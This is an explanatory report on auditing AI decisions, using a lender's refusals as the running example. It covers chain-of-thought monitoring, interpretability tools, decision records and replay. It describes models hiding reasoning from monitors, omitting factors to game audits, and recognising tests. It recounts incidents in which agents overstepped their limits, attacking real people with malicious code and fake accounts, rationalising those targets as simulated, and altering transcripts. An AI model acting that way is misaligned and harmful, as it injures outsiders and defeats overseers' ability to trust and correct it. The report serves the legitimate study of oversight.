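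The ability to reason without written steps seems to be a by-product of general progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and after some design changes. Later training can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI's researchers expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

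Models' control over their chains of thought has changed quickly. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of control as reassuring. By September, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra described a model that had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company had seen no evidence of hidden codes in the text.

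### When the text has to carry the work

There is also good evidence that reading a model's chain of thought helps with monitoring. In an earlier set of evaluations, OpenAI found that longer chains of thought made models easier to monitor, and that reading them worked far better than looking only at actions and final outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this kind of monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, but promising enough for developers to invest in.

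How well the written reasoning reflects the model's computation depends largely on the difficulty of the task. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, its later steps must depend on results in the earlier text, so someone who reads a long calculation is seeing part of the computation. If the model could have produced the same answer without writing anything, the text can be incomplete or wrong without affecting the answer.

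Monitoring is also easier than explaining. A monitor only needs the text to contain some sign of trouble, while a refusal letter has to give the principal reasons correctly. A chain of thought can therefore be good enough for monitoring but not for a refusal letter.

An ordinary credit decision is an easy task. A person can check an application against rules U and T in about a minute, and GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people much longer without writing out its reasoning. Ranking two short CVs is probably easy too. A lender should therefore assume that its model didn't need the reasoning text to reach its decision. A business loan that depends on reconciling several years of accounts might be different, because the model would be more likely to need the figures it writes down.

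Developers may be able to improve a model's written reasoning through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their final output. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because of training to shorten it. In models without that problem, it made the reasoning more relevant to the answer. Informative reasoning may still leave out a cause, however, so a reader could predict a refusal perfectly from reasoning that never mentions the postcode.

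A lender can also design the system so that the written steps determine the decision. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code and the code produces the answer. The lender's model could extract the utilisation, the age of the file and any earlier loan, and ordinary software could then apply the two rules. Anyone could check the extracted figures against the application. This works for structured tasks like applying fixed rules, but not for open-ended judgements such as whether a candidate seems suited to a job.

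### Checking only the factors a model reports

Testing reasons by rerunning applications costs money, and checking only the factors the model has named reduces that cost. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also rewards a model for leaving factors out.

In their set-up, a model answers a question and then gives each factor a number from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. To check a factor, the auditor replaces it several times and counts how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the squared gap between its number and the measured share. On average, the penalty for each check is

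(*p* − *Δ*)² + *Δ*(1 − *Δ*)/*n*

where *p* is the reported number, *Δ* is the true share of replacements that change the answer, and *n* is the number of reruns. The second term is measurement noise, which costs points even when the report is accurate.

Suppose half of the possible replacements for an applicant's income would change the decision, so *Δ* is 0.5, and each check uses three reruns. The penalty for a truthful report is then 0.083 points per check. If factors with higher reported numbers get more checks, reporting 0 means that nobody checks income, so there is no penalty. But if the auditor chooses factors without looking at the report, the penalty for reporting 0 is 0.333 points per check, four times the penalty for a truthful report.

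Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that worked out the highest-scoring report for each of 4,000 cases:

| How the auditor chooses factors to check | Factors the program reported truthfully |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the reported numbers | 63.1% |
| The same, with a bonus for each reported factor checked | 36.5% |
| 10% of the checks independent of the report | about 98% |
| All checks independent of the report | 100% |

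Under the first rule, the program set the other 36.9% of factors to zero. The bonus was meant to discourage such omissions, but it led the program to exaggerate factors that had no influence, which made up 63.1% of the total. The program had reported the same percentage of factors truthfully under the first rule. This match suggests that those truthful reports were mostly zeros for irrelevant factors, and that the program omitted nearly every factor that mattered.

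Ten per cent is not always enough. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the smallest independent share at which full honesty scores better than reporting nothing. In a case with four factors, two with a *Δ* of 0.5 and two with no influence, and three reruns per check, the independent share has to exceed 40%. With 30 reruns there is much less noise, and the share only has to exceed 6.25%. If altering a factor always or never changes the answer, there is no noise and any independent share is enough.

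The researchers tested whether five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families respond to these incentives. They used questions from four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions that combine several passages), BBQ (social bias) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions about evidence). When the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always left everything out under the first rule and reported truthfully under the independent rule. When the prompt only described the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

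Current models don't reliably work out how to exploit an audit. But a company that trained its model to score well on a badly designed audit could unintentionally teach the model to omit factors from the reasons it gives.

The models' ordinary reports were often inaccurate anyway. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.965 on GSM8K, 0.783 on HotpotQA, 0.709 on BBQ and 0.458 on StrategyQA. A report that gave every factor 0.5 would score at least 0.75, because no factor could be off by more than 0.5. The models' average scores on BBQ and StrategyQA were therefore lower than the score of that uninformative report.

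In one BBQ case, Helen and John interview for an engineering job. Helen does badly on the mathematics questions, John does well, and the model has to say who is good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose John and reported that identity had no influence, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the identity factor. They treat this as hidden reliance on gender. But swapping their identities could make Helen the one who did well, which would also change the correct answer, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

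The audit also changes only one factor at a time, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When an applicant meets both of the lender's rules, the audit would give a perfect score to a report that assigns zero to every factor, as would infidelity measured one factor at a time.

### Using a stored chain of thought in an audit

A chain of thought is most useful to an auditor as a source of leads. If it discusses the applicant's postcode, the auditor should change the postcode, run the application through the model again, and then look for the same effect in other files. A chain of thought that never mentions the postcode is only weak evidence that the postcode had no effect, because these texts often leave out factors known to have influenced the output.

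Comparing the text with the refusal letter can also reveal a conflict. If the reasoning discusses a ten-month-old file but the letter cites card balances, at least one of them misstates the basis of the refusal, and the lender should find out which before sending anything. To allow this comparison, the audit file should contain the full reasoning from the time of the decision, with any later justification labelled as later. The stored text's value as evidence also depends on the rest of the record. Text that researchers generate from a model's activations needs a separate label because a different process produces it.

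The lender shouldn't copy a reason from the chain of thought into an adverse action notice until it has changed the fact cited in that reason, rerun the model, and found that the result supports the reason.

The reruns also need to cover facts that the text leaves out. If the lender can run 500 checks across its 200 refusals, it could use 450 to test factors that appear in the reasoning and 50 to test fields picked at random from the applications. Only those 50 could uncover an influence that none of the texts mention, such as the postcode.

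## Reading a model's internal activity for one output

An influence that a model's written reasoning omits still passes through the model's activations. Researchers now have methods for examining the activations behind one output. Unlike a circuit averaged over a task, the results concern a single case. Some methods trace how parts of the model affected one another as it produced the answer, and others translate the activations at one point into words.

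### Tracing one answer through a substitute model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which are diagrams of the internal steps that led from one prompt to one output. Earlier researchers had tried to build such diagrams from individual neurons, but many neurons seemed to have several unrelated roles, as Miller-Lynch notes in slides on the paper. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced part of the model with something easier to read.

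They replaced the multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each word after the attention heads have moved it there. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, is a second network that learns to produce the same outputs while keeping only a few of its internal features active at a time. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can often match to a concept, such as "number ending in 91". On its own, the substitute is a rough copy. The largest one chose the same next word as the original model on only 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper.

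To draw the graph for one prompt, researchers:

1. Run the original model and record where its attention heads looked and how it rescaled its signals.
2. Hold both of these fixed in the substitute. The effect of one internal feature on a later one is then linear, so doubling the feature's activity doubles its effect.
3. Add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, so that the two match exactly on this prompt.
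4. Multiply each feature's activity by the strength of its connection to each later feature or possible output. The product is its contribution.
5. Work backwards from the output and remove features and connections that contributed little.

Suppose the graph for a refusal gives "refuse" a lead of 5 points. A feature for young credit files has an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5, so it contributes 3 points. A feature for missing loans contributes 1 point, and error terms contribute the other. Nobody can trace the error terms' point back to the application, because error terms are the part the substitute did not reproduce. If the postcode affected the refusal through them, the graph would not show it. The graph also doesn't show why the attention heads attended to one field rather than another, since the second step takes that as given.

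Even a clear graph describes the substitute, which may compute the same output differently from the original model. Researchers therefore test the graph on the original. They might suppress the pattern for young files and check whether the refusal weakens and whether later features change as the graph predicts.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is still useful for research because scientists can concentrate on the prompts with clear graphs, but an auditor has to explain the refusal in dispute even if its graph is unclear.

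### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into text, then turns the text back into an activation to see how much the translation preserved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each one consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

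- The verbalizer receives the activation at one word, taken from one layer, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the activation.

Training aims to make the recreated activation as close as possible to the original:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. An autoencoder that always output the average would explain none of the variance and score 0, while a perfect one would score 1. The paper's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

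An explanation can score well and still contain a false claim, because training scores the explanation as a whole. Suppose the verbalizer reads an activation from a loan application and writes that the applicant has a short credit history and lives in Leeds, when the applicant lives in York. The reconstructor can still do well by ignoring the city. Or the activation may encode little more than "city in northern England", which "Leeds" conveys as well as "York". Training could even make "Leeds" the verbalizer's usual word for that region.

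Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the verbalizer wasn't passing on information through odd wording. But these tests wouldn't catch a false detail such as "Leeds", which would survive translation. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the missing part could include the deciding factor.

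The start of training is another reason for caution. Before the two models learn to reconstruct anything, they practise on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. The verbalizer therefore first learns to write plausible guesses about a model's thinking. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

To study false claims, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had another model compare the claims in its explanations with the texts. A substantial share were false, and further training did not reduce that share. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, one explanation of a text on Korean historical records named a source the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely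 to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but results for single texts were too noisy to check individual claims this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and trust a specific claim more if it keeps reappearing. They could test this rule only on claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what a model suspected or planned can't be checked this way.

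The rule also favours the least specific statements. For example, "concern about credit history" might recur throughout a refusal while "ten-month-old file" appears once, even though the applicant needs the more specific statement.

### Whether the answer depended on it

An activation can encode something that has no effect on the output. A model that reads an application probably represents the postcode somewhere, because the postcode is in the text. To find out whether a representation affects the output, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

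Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break suggested that the model had already planned the word. The researchers changed the explanation's rabbits to mice, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and called the difference between the two resulting activations *Δ*. Then they pushed the model's real activation at the line break in that direction:

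new *h* = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · *Δ*/‖*Δ*‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest the plan may be spread over several words or matter more at a different layer. A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the reading was wrong.

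A successful attempt is also weaker evidence than it seems, since pushing the model hard towards mice might put mice into many poems. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model as before, it gave odd numbers much more often.

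When rerun without the formula, the model always gave an odd number, which was enough to show that the formula caused the even answers. Reading the model's internal activity added evidence that the formula did this through a representation of what would earn a reward. But the effect was fragile. It varied with the size of the reward, and the experiment apparently can't be repeated through Anthropic's public service.

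In another case, the researchers used both kinds of method to explain one answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 to use a software tool to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's result did.

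The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An auditor who read only that explanation might have drawn a much more serious conclusion.

Readings can also miss things. The researchers used the autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in the readings for more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in its text. But on a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, mentions of being tested appeared more often in the text than in the readings. The researchers had sampled only 50 positions from each long response, and even readings taken next to an explicit mention showed no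 sign of it. As with a chain of thought, the absence of the postcode from a reading would prove little.

### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on examples whose answers they already know from an instruction in the conversation. An auditor who suspects that the postcode mattered could ask the oracle about it directly instead of hoping that it appears in an autoencoder's output.

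A question to an oracle can suggest its own answer. If an oracle answers yes when asked whether an activation represents a Russian-speaking user, the answer may come from the question rather than the activation. A mention of Russian is better evidence when the question didn't suggest it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better training might reduce both problems.

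Some tools produce only a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which applies one fixed linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. In their tests, the lens detected intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. A fixed calculation leaves much less room for invention than a language model does, but someone still has to work out what a list such as "file", "short" and "risk" means for the decision.

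### An English prompt and a Russian reply

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that got a Russian reply, the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before any plausible clue had appeared in the prompt. The prompt did mention vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the reply did not depend on that word. They then studied five conversations with different reply languages. In each, the explanations persistently mentioned the eventual language and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

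This pattern suggested an error in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in their original languages, the model could have learned to guess each user's "real" language from slight hints. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

The researchers drew their hypothesis from the internal readings and used the rerun to rule out one rival explanation. The strongest evidence for the cause came from the training data, where they found an unusual error that the readings had led them to predict. A stricter test would be to train the model without those examples and see whether the switching stopped. Even if it did, that would explain why the model tended to switch languages, but not why it switched in this conversation and not in many others.

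### Attacks on real people during security tests

In a July 2026 test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that nobody was harmed.

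The model's reasoning referred to the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation with reruns. On long tasks, the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue on a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer.

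With about four additions, the model answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

If the attack had depended on mistaking the maintainer for a simulation, additions that changed the model's answers should have made attacks rarer. The reruns are therefore strong evidence against the reason the model gave. They don't rule out that the idea of a simulation played a part, because an answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides the model during the task. While attacking, the model often still argued that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers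 use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

They suggest that the model's safety training may have worked less well on long tasks than on direct questions, but add that checking this would require detailed information about the training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Internal readings could help here, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using their measure only for relative comparisons, and differences between two models' autoencoders could distort even those.

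### Internal readings beside reruns

Anthropic had published a study of four other incidents in September 2026. In one of them, Mythos 5 was working on an exercise that supposedly had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic first accepted that the model believed this, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements.

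Reruns again gave the clearest evidence. The researchers restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet did stop every upload by the original route.

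Recent activity also seemed to matter. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing in the text, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

The internal readings were less conclusive. For 234 of its actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these, the autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, versus 8.2% in a comparison set. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

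Some of the readings have innocent explanations. In 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the readings consistently referred to rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so these readings may only describe the text. A reading that "a real checkout page" had loaded may also describe the page rather than any hidden doubt.

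Another of the four incidents shows how reruns can explain one specific decision. An internal research model had broken into outside systems, but stopped after recognising the name of a real company. Anthropic reran it from that point with different changes:

| Change to the transcript | Runs that stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Identifying details made to look fictitious | 0% |
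| Model's reasoning begins by calling the environment simulated | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Model's reasoning begins by calling the environment real | 100% |

Applying Tian and Pearl's formula to the first two rows, with *p* = 0.055 and *q* = 0, gives a probability of necessity of 1. If those measured rates are accurate, the model would not have stopped in the original run if the company had not looked real. Yet it did not stop in almost 95% of reruns with the same details. "It recognised a real company" is therefore a good reason for the original decision, but it does not reliably predict what the model will do next time.

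Anthropic trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than reruns or internal readings, because researchers have more experience interpreting what a model writes. That ranking is hard to accept for questions of cause, since relying on the written reasoning led to the company's initial mistake. Anthropic also has the most confidence in results that compare one condition with another, as the reruns do. Researchers also searched the training data, which had settled the matter for the Russian reply. This time they found examples of biased reasoning in training transcripts, but no single root cause.

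### How reliable the tools are and who can use them

Lindsey says one reason Anthropic needs these tools despite their weaknesses is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text may reveal less. Lindsey's team has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely but has made more progress translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

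A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which it could measure progress, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team's statement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Those behaviours include agents working through long chains of thought, as in the incidents above.

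Reading activations requires running the model with access to its internals. Anyone with enough computing power can do this for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of such models, and Anthropic later released code and ready-made autoencoders for several of them. For a closed model, only the developer and people it gives access to can read activations. A lender that rents a closed model through an online service normally receives only text, so it would have to ask the supplier to read the activations.

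The amount of computation required is a further limit. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 powerful AI chips. Each explanation is about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. A short credit application would be manageable, but for an agent that worked for a day, investigators would have to choose which moments to read and could miss the important one.

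Outside investigators depend on what the developer allows. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and employees. METR had far less to work with after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, nobody could rerun the agents' decisions or read the activations behind them. A lender could be in the same position if its supplier withdrew a model before an applicant disputed a refusal.

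## What a decision record can prove

Once a supplier withdraws a model, investigators have to rely on what someone saved when the model made the decision. A complete decision record contains the inputs, model version, settings, retrieved material, tool calls and human steps behind one decision. Many organisations keep much less. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), written for the privacy association IAPP, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot observe that companies using an AI service often log inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds. Research systems have similar gaps. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

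### The record of one refusal

Suppose the invented lender hands its applications to an agent, a language model that works in several steps and uses software tools. One application comes from the person who met only rule T, with a young credit file and no earlier loan. The agent fetches a credit report, looks up the lending policy, runs a risk calculator and recommends refusal. A loan officer confirms it. A good record would contain these entries:

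| Entry | Content | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The application, plus all text the lender's software added | What information the agent started with |
| Model and prompt | Dated model version, prompt version 12, serving software and chips | Which system made the recommendation, and whether anyone can run it again |
| Sampling settings | The settings sent to the supplier, including any seed | Whether chance could have affected the answer |
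| Retrieved documents | Full text of the credit report and of policy version 7, with times | Whether the report was about the right person and the policy was in force |
| Tool calls | Figures sent to the risk calculator, and its answer of 8% | Whether the agent used the right figures |
| Output | The agent's full text, and the word "refuse" that the software took from it | Whether the software read the answer correctly |
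| Thresholds | Refuse if the risk of default exceeds 10% | Whether a fixed limit required the refusal |
| Human approval | The officer's name, the time, and what was on the screen | Who approved the refusal, and on what information |

An auditor can use this record to rule out some reasons for the refusal. The calculated risk was 8%, so the 10% limit did not require a refusal. Rule T in the policy did require one, but the application also contained a postcode, and the record doesn't show whether the agent applied rule T or reacted to the postcode. The record proves what went in, what came out and who approved it, but not why the model produced that output.

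The agent's written reason belongs in the record too, but it only proves that the agent wrote it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks an agent's own account as the weakest kind of evidence, below internal logs, reruns and inspection of the model, and outside confirmation as the strongest. In its invented example, the agent's count of shares bought is 3,000, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. For the lender, the equivalent of the broker's statement would be the credit agency's own copy of the report.

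### Records that look complete

A log can have every field filled in and still be wrong about what happened. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's text, it entered a default, such as "quarantine", and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. The logs also give the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests didn't set one. If the lender's software entered "refuse" whenever it couldn't read an answer, some refusals would have no reason in the model. The record therefore needs both the agent's text and the software's reading of it. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), distinguishes whether a record preserves the actions that ran from whether two runs agree.

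Someone can also alter a record later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* requires entries to be read-only or to show any tampering. A similar rule already requires US securities brokers to keep electronic records on storage that nobody can overwrite, or to keep a trail of changes from which the original can be recreated.

Saved files are useful to an auditor only if the auditor can find the right ones. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave an AI auditor the records of 44 runs. When the files were organised by stage and linked, the auditor found all the evidence requested and could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43.2% of the evidence and could replay none of the decisions. The replays reused a saved proposal instead of generating a new one, so they did not test whether a model would produce the same proposal again.

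### Why the same input can give a different answer

An auditor would normally start by rerunning the decision with the same input. At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so the answer should be the same. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reported that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

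The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. This barely affects the model's probabilities, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and all the later text then builds on that token. A close loan decision could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server.

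Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the method was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, a program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the slowdown there as about 34%.

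Two later projects tried to achieve repeatability with less loss of speed. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing exact repeatability could cut a whole batch's speed by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. It proposes guaranteeing repeatability only for the requests that need it, which would suit a service that handles a few credit decisions among many ordinary chats. *CoRun* (August 2026) pads batches to repeatable shapes so that the server can keep using most of its faster routines.

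Besides batch size, a server's reuse of earlier calculations can change a model's answers. Servers save time by reusing calculations for text they have already processed, and an agent resends its whole growing transcript at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse on 80 multi-step tasks, sending one request at a time so that batch size could not affect the results. With reuse off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. For one Qwen model, turning reuse on changed 37.4% of the runs, or 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits each. Restoring the server's stored calculations made the results repeatable again, but ordinary requests don't include that information. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips can also change answers.

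A lender that runs its own model can record or control all of this, but one that rents a model through an online service usually can't. That lender should expect some replays to come out differently even when it changes nothing, and should report how often this happens.

### Replaying an agent

An agent can reach the same decision through different steps. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. It gave the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that refers a problem to a person. A lender that compared only final decisions would miss this difference.

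How often repeated runs all agree depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A claim that a decision "replayed consistently" therefore means little without the number of runs.

The tester must also choose whether to let the agent use its tools again or give it the saved responses. Three months after the refusal, this applicant's credit file would be over a year old and rule T would no longer apply, so if the agent used its tools again, an approval would tell the tester nothing about the original decision. Saved responses avoid this problem, but the tester must decide what to do if the agent requests something it did not request the first time.

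Some actions, such as sending the refusal letter, should not be repeated during a replay. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) recommends that developers label in advance the tools that take such actions, and that a replay record each action it skips.

### Changing one fact

An unchanged replay shows how reliably the agent refuses this application. To find out which facts the refusal depends on, the lender can alter the replay:

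1. Restore the recorded model, prompt, settings and tool responses.
2. Run the case unchanged many times.
3. Change one fact everywhere it appears, including in the credit report and other retrieved documents.
4. Run the altered case the same number of times.
5. Report both refusal rates and their uncertainty.

With invented results for this applicant, the report might look like this:

| Change | Refusals in 50 runs | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
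|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 81% to 97% |
| Credit file five years old | 4 | 3% to 19% |
| Different postcode | 45 | 79% to 96% |

If the measured rates were exact, Tian and Pearl's formula would give a probability of between 91% and 100% that the original refusal depended on the young file, and between 2% and 11% that it depended on the original postcode. The lender would then have good evidence for citing the young file and fairly good evidence against citing the postcode. The record alone could not provide either. The lender would still need to test the missing loan, since the refusal may have depended on that too.

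Researchers use the same procedure to find mistakes in the middle of an agent's work. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results, keeps everything before that point identical and reruns the rest. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a failed run to just before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with another and let the agent continue five times. They also run five continuations from the original action and subtract their success rate from that of the replacement. Without that comparison, a useless correction could look effective when the agent would have recovered anyway. In another dataset they cite, 6.9% of failures disappeared when researchers simply reran the agent.

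Mahale gives a mathematical example of how reruns can mislead. An invented agent takes four steps, of which two are irrelevant. A retrieval gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later action copies that result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the action. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome when a tester redraws one step:

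| Step redrawn | Later steps also redrawn | Later steps reuse their original random draws |
|---|---|---|
| First irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Final action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the middle column, the first irrelevant step appears to matter as much as the retrieval. This happens because the tester has also redrawn the retrieval, which comes later. Reusing the original random draws fixes this, but only if the record contains them. Mahale notes that developers can save this information with no overhead if they design the system to record it, but can't add it afterwards.

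Even then, a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one in ten original runs, the final action reverses the retrieval result. If the run is repeated with the same random draw, the action reverses whatever the retrieval returns, so one is always 0 and the other 1. The outcome stays at 0.5, and the retrieval appears to have no effect.

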